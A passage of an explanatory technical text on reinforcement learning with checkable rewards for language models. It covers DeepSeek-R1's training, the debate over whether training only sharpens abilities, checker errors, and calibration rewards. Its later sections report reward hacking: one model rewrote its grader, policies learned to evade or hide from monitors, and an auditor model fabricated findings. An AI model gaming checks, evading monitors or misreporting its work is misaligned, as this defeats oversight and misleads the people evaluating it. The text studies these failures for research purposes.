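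At each training step, the policy generated 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts over the 10,400 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The rollouts also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. After 8,200 steps, the developers doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped, so some of the final score comes from the higher limit.

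The policy also began to revise its own work. In one rollout on an equation with nested square roots, it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back to the first line. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in such passages at one point in training.

The developers describe this as self-evolution, but they also report that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages held many answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The run is therefore strong evidence that a final-answer reward can make long, self-correcting reasoning far more common, but much weaker evidence that the reward created that kind of reasoning.

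### The stages after R1-Zero

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. A final-answer reward does nothing to discourage this, since the checker only compares answers. To get a more usable model, the developers went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. The model imitated a few thousand readable traces. Annotators and another language model had rewritten these from R1-Zero's correct rollouts.
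2. It went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a separate test, this extra reward slightly lowered performance.
3. The developers collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks for the model to imitate.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkers with learned reward models.

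The table shows the scores after each stage on two mathematics competitions (AIME and the Chinese CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and a test of instruction following (IF-Eval).

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
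| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

The finished model follows instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it is only 1.9 points ahead on AIME and is behind on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. This suggests that R1-Zero, trained with rewards for final answers and format, already had most of the reasoning skill needed for these tests. AIME scores rose 15 points from stage 1 to stage 2, the closest thing in this pipeline to a before-and-after test of reinforcement learning.

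### Training without a value model

DeepSeek's developers used GRPO partly because they doubted that a critic could predict the outcome of a long trace. The more often a policy revises its work, the less the first half of a rollout helps predict the answer. They compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, by training a smaller model on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with *λ* at its common default of 0.95, but came close to it with *λ* at 1. Since an inaccurate critic doesn't bias the gradient when *λ* is 1, PPO probably did worse at 0.95 because it relied too heavily on an inaccurate critic.

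Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also dropped the value model when it trained Kimi k1.5 in early 2025, but for a different reason. Its developers argued that a mistake followed by a recovery is worth reinforcing. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of solving a problem, makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 30%, then corrects it and reaches the right answer. With an accurate value model, the mistake would get an advantage of −0.30, so training would discourage it. A final-answer reward reinforces the whole sequence, so the policy learns to try different approaches and correct its mistakes.

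That is true of a single rollout. Over many rollouts, though, the mistake averages −0.30, because 70% of the rollouts containing it fail. Both methods discourage the mistake and encourage the recovery. The argument is stronger against a critic whose estimates don't account for possible recovery, an error that the long traces of 2025 made likely.

### What developers disclose

Developers of the strongest reasoning models often publish little about their training data, and a benchmark score doesn't reveal how much of a model's skill comes from final-answer rewards. DeepSeek's account remains useful because it lists the questions and the reward for each kind of task:

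| Task | Questions | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Competitive programming | 17,000 | Test cases |
| Repairing software | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Learned preference model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Learned safety model |

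None of these rewards scores individual reasoning steps. The helpfulness model evaluates only the summary that the user sees, to minimize interference with the reasoning. The safety model also evaluates the reasoning, and was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

R1's developers left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because proofs are hard to grade. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and they report that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering tasks.

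Outsiders can study a training run properly only if they can train the model themselves or get copies saved during training. The research institute Ai2 provides material for this kind of study with its Olmo 3 models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Olmo 3*. The model card for *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* describes the RL-Zero models as an experimental set for studying reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

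### Which problems improve

An average score may not show which problems a model has learned to solve. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) grouped the 30 questions of AIME 2025 by how often the initial model for Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero solved them. The hard questions were those it never solved in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch split the rest evenly into a medium group, with an initial success rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%. Training greatly improved success on the easy questions, but the final model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard ones. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

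Some of this pattern would appear even if training multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on every question. If that factor were five, a question with a 22.7% success rate would rise to 59%, one at 3.8% would rise to 16%, and one at 0.01% would rise to only 0.05%, so 32 attempts at it would still almost certainly all fail. When the factor is close to one, the gain is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is largest at 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%.

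*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that the policy improved most on problems it solved some of the time. When it had solved a problem between one and six times in eight attempts, its success rate was 16 to 18 percentage points higher the next time the problem came up. The gains were 5 and 2 points at the two ends of the range of success rates. The paper attributes much of the early progress to finishing, which means reaching an answer before the rollout hits its length limit. Finishing accounted for 48% of the variation in reward within groups early in training, and 21% once the policy had mostly learned to finish. Finishing helps earn reward on every problem, so its gradient adds up over the whole batch, whereas an idea that solves one hard problem may not help with the next.

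The base model seems to strongly influence which problems training will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen runs from two base models and found that independent runs improved on many of the same problems, in a pattern specific to the base model. Existing trained checkpoints were therefore better predictors of which problems would improve than signals available before training.

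The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training on easy problems lowered pass@128, while training on hard ones raised it, even though the reward on the hard problems barely improved. But long training on hard problems gradually reduced the policy's ability to solve easy ones, which lowered pass@1. Losses on easy problems can therefore hide progress on hard ones in an average over both.

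### Getting a first success on a hard problem

GRPO gets no reward gradient from a group of rollouts that all fail, so the policy needs at least one success to start learning a problem. More attempts help if the chance of success on each one isn't too small. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the base model solved 24% of the hard training problems at least once in 64 attempts. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt, it solved 44%, and the number was still rising. But at a success rate of 3%, a group of 16 contains a success only 39% of the time.

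The same paper reports that further training on 60 hard problems that the policy could occasionally solve raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, or to 31% when the policy also replayed earlier experience. Success did not improve on the other 293 hard problems in the training set or on the held-out problems. Showing the policy a teacher's derivation raised success from 12% to 59% on the problems covered, but not on similar problems. The policy may have learned these solutions one at a time. The paper does not establish whether the benefit spreads to problems that the policy already solves now and then, because it checked only problems that were rarely solved.

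Rewarding the policy for trying more varied text doesn't seem to be enough. The experiments in *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration* used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. A bonus for less predictable tokens failed to help, and so did a looser clipping limit like DAPO's. (Failing 128 times doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. A policy with a 1% chance of success would do so 28% of the time.)

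An older remedy is the reverse curriculum, which starts the policy near the end of a known correct solution. In the tree with 20 two-way choices and one correct path, a random policy needs about a million rollouts to get its first reward. If the program supplies the first 19 choices, the policy succeeds half the time and quickly learns the last one. The program then supplies 18 choices, then 17, and so on back to the beginning. Each stage needs only a few rollouts, so the whole path takes dozens instead of a million. Real solutions don't divide so neatly, and the method needs a correct solution to start from. The experiments in *Save the Good Prefix* suggest that the correct beginnings of the policy's own failed attempts could sometimes replace that solution.

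*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) observes that GRPO doesn't raise a model's upper limit when even hundreds of attempts at a problem fail. Its method, NuRL, adds hints during training that make such problems easier without giving away the first steps. Papernotes' summary of the paper says the model writes these hints itself, in abstract terms that don't reveal the answer. It also reports that NuRL beat GRPO with three models on six benchmarks and raised pass@k.

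Noukhovitch's remedy for the Matthew effect, Never Give Up, also concentrates on hard problems. Noukhovitch applied it to both mathematics and code.

### The case that training only sharpens

If training mostly improves accuracy on problems the model could already sometimes solve, it may not be teaching the model anything new. Researchers call this sharpening, because the policy concentrates its probability on fewer answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after training.

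The experiments tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

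An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true of the same pair of models:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model is about three times as good on a single attempt, but it has practically lost problem B.

Lucky guesses could also explain this result, since the models had 256 attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the numbers were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of unit tests.

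They also argued that the trained models' solutions were already among those the base model was likely to write. The evidence for this is thinner. They took 16 solutions by each model to two problems and scored them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token on average. A single unusual choice barely changes the average over a long text. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives one decisive token a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A solution could therefore depend on a step that the base model would almost never produce and still have an ordinary perplexity.

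Yue and colleagues found that changing the algorithm made little difference. They trained with six methods, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, and compared each trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256. The gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points on held-out problems from the same collection. This is a demanding standard, because closing the gap would require a model to solve as many problems in one attempt as the base model solves in 256. As one run continued, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, recovered only part of that drop.

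By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model would not have found by itself, whereas training with a final-answer reward can only reinforce what the model itself writes.

### Where the errors go

In November 2026, Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, examined the same effect by dividing a model's errors on single attempts into four layers:

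| Layer | Errors | Effect of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disappear when sampling is less random | Fewer |
| 2 | Disappear with majority voting | Fewer |
| 3 | Correct answer appears, but another is more frequent | More |
| 4 | Correct answer never appears | No change |

GRPO reduced errors almost only in the first two layers, and lowering the temperature and taking a vote could also remove those errors without training. In the third layer, GRPO made the most frequent answer more frequent even though that answer was wrong.

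Fan traces this to the objective itself. Let *q*(*a*) be the share of the policy's samples that end in answer *a*, and *a*\* the correct answer. Then pass@1 is simply *q*(*a*\*), and it splits into two parts:

$$q(a^*)=\tfrac12\Bigl[2q(a^*)-\sum_a q(a)^2\Bigr]+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The bracketed expression is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, written so that higher is better. On average, it is highest when the policy gives each answer as often as that answer is right. The last term measures only how concentrated the answers are, so it rises as the policy favours one answer more strongly, whether or not that answer is right.

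This matters even though the reward comes only from correct answers, because a policy can't always tell problems apart. Suppose that on a certain type of problem its first method is right 60% of the time and its second method is right the other 40%, and it can't tell which case it faces. If it always uses the first method, pass@1 is 60%. If it uses the first method 60% of the time and the second 40%, pass@1 drops to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Training on pass@1 therefore favours always using the first method. But with two attempts, the mixed policy succeeds 76% of the time, while the policy that always uses the first method stays at 60%. The mixed policy also gets the better Brier score, 0.52 to 0.20. Fan's proposed method builds on this by treating the spread of sampled answers as a forecast of which one is correct.

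Yue and colleagues found that the number of problems with no correct answer went up, while Fan's fourth layer stayed the same size. The number of samples may explain the difference, because a problem whose correct answers have become rare still counts in the third layer if the sample is large enough to contain one.

### Replies from longer and different training

Most of the runs that Yue and colleagues tested were much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps (their first programming model trained for 832). They left open whether more training would change the result. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed ProRL v2 to test extended training. According to NVIDIA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps in five domains kept improving on both pass@1 and pass@k. The recipe included dynamic sampling, a higher upper clipping limit, and regular updates of the reference model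 for the KL penalty. This result contradicts the idea that pass@k must fall, but the run changed the length, the problems and the algorithm together, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model, in line with the theory that easy problems help a policy learn hard ones.

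Other experiments find both effects in one model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mostly teaches formatting, and that longer training adds a modest improvement in reasoning. It also examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model already had a 23.5% success rate on these problems with a single attempt, which makes it less surprising that it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

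A stricter test needs problems that the base model can't solve at all. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) came closer to this by starting reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%. But at a 2% success rate, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including at least one success, so training still had some correct answers to reinforce.

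*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) has the clearest evidence for new ability. Its models solve puzzles through a series of rewriting steps, and on the hardest puzzles the elementary steps take up too much of the length limit, so the policy has to find shortcuts. The base model produced practically no complete solutions to these puzzles even in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the policy reliably solved them within 16. Imitating correct rollouts worked faster at first, then levelled off while reinforcement learning continued to improve. Because an invalid shortcut could also earn the reward, the paper examines the solutions as well as counting correct answers.

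The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because sharpening each step can produce a new ability over many steps. In the tree, for instance, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the policy's chance of solving a 200-step problem from almost zero to about 13%. The base model could already get each step right 90% of the time, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced a full solution. The benchmarks on which the base models overtook the trained ones contain mostly shorter problems, where a few hundred attempts can make up for unreliable steps.

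## Correct answers from faulty reasoning, guessing and weak checkers

A final-answer reward equally reinforces whatever came before a passing result, whether that was a sound solution, a solution whose mistakes happened to cancel, or a lucky guess. An unreliable checker also rewards some wrong answers. These problems need different remedies, because a more accurate checker stops rewarding wrong answers but still can't distinguish a guess from a calculation.

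### Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer

The classroom solution with its 3 boys got the full reward from a checker that made no mistake. Whether training makes such solutions more common depends on how often flawed reasoning succeeds compared with sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work this out for GRPO. Let *s* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, *α* their success rate, and *β* the success rate of the rest. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

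$$A_{\text{sound}}=(1-s)(\alpha-\beta),\qquad A_{\text{flawed}}=-s(\alpha-\beta)$$

If sound reasoning succeeds more often, GRPO makes it more common, although the reward never refers to it.

The theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one group, which can hide a successful shortcut. In this invented example, the average reward is 0.54:

| Kind of reasoning | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Average advantage |
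|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 80% | +0.26 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 90% | +0.36 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 40% | 10% | −0.44 |

The flawed rollouts together succeed 37% of the time, well below 80%, so the theorem's condition holds and sound reasoning becomes more common at first. But the shortcut grows faster. Once most of the other flawed rollouts have disappeared, flawed reasoning succeeds more often than sound reasoning. The condition then fails, and training starts to replace sound solutions with the shortcut.

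Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, using a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if another language model judges the reasoning correct and complete. The trained model beat its base model on this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They conclude that lucky answers explain why base models catch up on ordinary pass@k. But Yue and colleagues had found sound solutions when they read the base model's work on hard problems, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Requiring complete reasoning may also penalize a base model that writes valid but terse solutions.

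Logic problems allow reasoning to be checked more exactly, because a program can determine whether each statement follows. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined 1,768 correct rollouts from a model trained only on final answers. Of their roughly 89,000 asserted steps, 94.6% followed from the problem, which leaves an average of nearly three per rollout that did not. The final answer followed from what the model had already established in 89.4% of the rollouts. A model that had learned from correct proofs scored 98.2% and 97.7% on the same two measures. In this test, outcome training produced mostly valid reasoning, but about one correct answer in ten lacked support.

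### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

A trace can also be irrelevant to the answer, whether or not it contains errors. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its traces. For causal importance, they cut each trace off after every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and asked another model to work out the answer from the rest, once with the question and once without. A trace is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

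Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. In matrix manipulation, for instance, the model got better at the task while its traces shrank to vague plans.

A low score for causal importance is ambiguous because the score depends on where the important step comes in the trace. Suppose one step raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9. If it comes nine tenths of the way through, the score is about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it comes one tenth of the way through and the model spends the rest of the trace checking its work, the score is 0.05, though the step mattered just as much. There is more convincing evidence from a second experiment, in which training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well or better on the tasks where both scores ended up low.

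Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Imitating a few good traces before reinforcement learning helped, and adding the two scores to the reward also helped without reducing accuracy. The model was small and many of the puzzles were easy enough to solve without written steps, so the result may not hold for problems that need long reasoning.

### Proofs and a verifier of the argument

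A proof has no final number to match, so a grader has to judge the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often approved proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and score it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor gaps, or 0 for a fatal error. The training reward was

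$$R=1-|s'-s|$$

where *s* is a mathematician's score and *s*′ the verifier's. A format check also had to pass.

This reward has the same weakness it was meant to fix, because the verifier can earn it with a faulty analysis. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets full reward for any analysis that ends in 0, even if the analysis reports a mistake that isn't there. The researchers added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Some of that rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, since those ratings were part of its reward.

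The model that writes the proofs must also grade them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A proof that scores 0 receives a reward of 0.24 if the assessment accurately describes its faults, and 0 if the assessment rates the proof as perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The researchers generated many analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier confirm the reported faults, and used the result as a new label. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds.

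The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the model can't have earned the scores by exploiting errors in its verifier. But the scores depend on a large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

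### Lucky guesses

Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of guessing an answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns 0.1 on average and declining to answer earns 0, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer costs 0.25, the guess earns

$$0.1\times1-0.9\times0.25=-0.125$$

and declining is better. With a penalty of *c*, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 20% here. A penalty can also do harm in training. A policy that solves a hard problem 5% of the time would learn to decline it, and would then stop producing the rare successes it could learn from.

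Multiple-choice questions make guessing easy. Suppose 40% of rollouts reason soundly and get the answer, and the other 60% pick an option at random. Guesses then make up 27% of the rewarded rollouts with four options and 13% with ten. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) adds that flawed reasoning may also favour particular options. The paper proposes improving the wrong options instead of removing all the options. Removing them would prevent this kind of luck, but it would also discard wrong options designed to attract faulty reasoning.

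Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the policy guess but make it state its confidence. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), asks for an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *z* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

A wrong answer receives a reward of −0.81 if the model states 90% confidence, but only −0.01 if it states 10%. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence and −0.8 if it states 100%. Because *p*² increases with *p*, the policy still maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

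Some measures of confidence, such as a logarithmic penalty, can give a policy a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose. With this penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if the policy reports 50% confidence, while an answer that is certainly wrong receives 0 if the policy reports 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

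| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Final answer only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Final answer, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row fits a model that reports near-certain confidence every time, since its calibration error is about 1 minus its accuracy in both cases (1 − 0.63 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46). Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the training task, its calibration error fell only because its accuracy rose.

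RLCR almost eliminated this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by about one point. A low calibration error doesn't by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that always reported 62% confidence would have one too. Damani and colleagues found that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the policy learned its overall accuracy much better than it learned which answers were right. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

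### Checkers that make mistakes

When a checker passes some wrong rollouts, they make up the largest share of rewarded rollouts on problems the policy rarely solves. Suppose 1% of rollouts are truly correct, and the checker passes all of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 rollouts, it rewards 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. If half the rollouts were correct, the same checker would reward 5,000 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, so about 2% of the rewarded rollouts would be wrong.

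Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected measured error rates from 58 studies. Some of the figures for mathematics are:

| Checker | Correct answers it rejects | Wrong answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 500 MATH problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, 500 MATH problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

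Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces many of these errors to ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference answer, and adds a small language model that rechecks answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, accepting only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

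Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests for one set of programming problems accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of those were wrong. A formal proof can also pass its checker without solving the intended problem, because the formal statement may not express that problem.

Language models are more flexible checkers than rules, but Llama-3-70B approved an average of 80.6% of wrong responses that consisted of only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on fixed test sets but easier for a policy to exploit during training.

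### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

Two thirds of the rewards in the example go to wrong rollouts, but training may still work. A correct rollout always gets the reward and a wrong one gets it 2% of the time. If the errors are random, the average update still favours correct rollouts, and the checker only weakens the signal by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where *ρ*⁺ is the share of wrong rollouts it accepts and *ρ*⁻ the share of correct ones it rejects. Here *J* is 0.98. Random errors add noise, but the policy has nothing to learn from them.

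Suppose the 198 wrong rollouts all use the same trick, and the trick always passes the checker. It gets the same reward as a correct solution, so training makes both more common by the same factor. Once the unrewarded rollouts have disappeared, the trick makes up two thirds of the policy's output.

Experiments show a similar contrast. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. After a policy was trained against a weak language-model judge, 94% of its outputs were nothing but "Thought Process:".

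Tolerance for random errors varies between models, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) removed the link between reward and correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Even rewarding incorrect answers helped. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

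If rewards are independent of what the model writes, the plain policy gradient is zero on average, so the steady improvement must come from something else. One proposed cause is clipping, which mainly keeps improbable tokens from becoming more likely, so random updates could strengthen the model's existing tendencies. For Qwen2.5-Math, these include reasoning in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this effect is too small to explain the improvement, and that some other models also improve.

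Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers. In support of this, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and on one uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The prompt matters as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some experiments left out the usual instruction to box the answer, which can substantially shift this model's starting score.

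*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The result changed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt can therefore elicit useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce.

The dispute is unresolved, but it weakens the evidence from other studies, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. A gain on an old mathematics benchmark doesn't show that a Qwen model learned anything from the reward unless the researchers also tried a random reward.

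### Passing the test without doing the task

Reward hacking is most direct when the policy satisfies the checker without doing the task. In one set of logic puzzles, the policy was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker only tested whether it labelled the given cases correctly. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. In a coding experiment where the policy could change the program that graded it, one model hacked the reward in 99.9% of its rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

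Models can learn to hack by imitating a small number of examples. Researchers fine-tuned six models on traces, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Developers have also reported reward hacking in recent frontier models, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. If a monitor reads the rollouts and penalises cheating, the policy may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some hacks that the monitors could not detect.

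### The safety case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in 2022 that it is safer to supervise a system's process than its outcomes. A system rewarded for results has a reason to influence how people measure them. A capable agent could get more reward by altering the tests, hiding a failure or misleading its evaluator. If supervisors instead approve each step on its merits, the system gets no extra reward for improving a later score by interfering with the measurement.

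Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent's incentives when an imperfect monitor penalises violations of safety rules. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and a penalty of 2 if the monitor catches a violation. It completes the task 30% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. With a 20% chance of detection, breaking the rules gives an average reward of 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, against 0.3 for following them. Following the rules gives the higher average reward only if the chance of detection exceeds 30%. Baum is concerned that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, and therefore less safe.

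Judges of reasoning steps can be fooled too, because a policy can learn to produce steps that merely look right. When researchers trained a policy with GRPO against one process reward model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the policy's responses. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. Under their first rewards, it learned to fabricate alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing pairs of investigations were more robust. Some developers do not reward or penalise the visible reasoning at all, because a policy that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it.

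Process supervision in this sense also differs from finer credit assignment. If a step ensures a pass by tampering with the tests, its advantage is large, and an accurate credit-assignment method would reinforce it. Step rewards remove the incentive to tamper only if they come from judging the step itself.

A reward can require both a good outcome and acceptable means. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* makes this point against the claim that reinforcement learning must favour reasoning aimed only at results. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for proofs comes close to this combination, but training and checking the judges required mathematicians.

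### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can spread without helping to earn the reward if it tends to occur in successful rollouts. Suppose 40% of rollouts are correct, and a boastful tone appears in 60% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 42% overall. If an update makes correct rollouts twice as probable relative to wrong ones, the tone rises to 47%, although the checker reads only the answer. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the change as

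$$\Delta T=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,x)}{\bar w}$$

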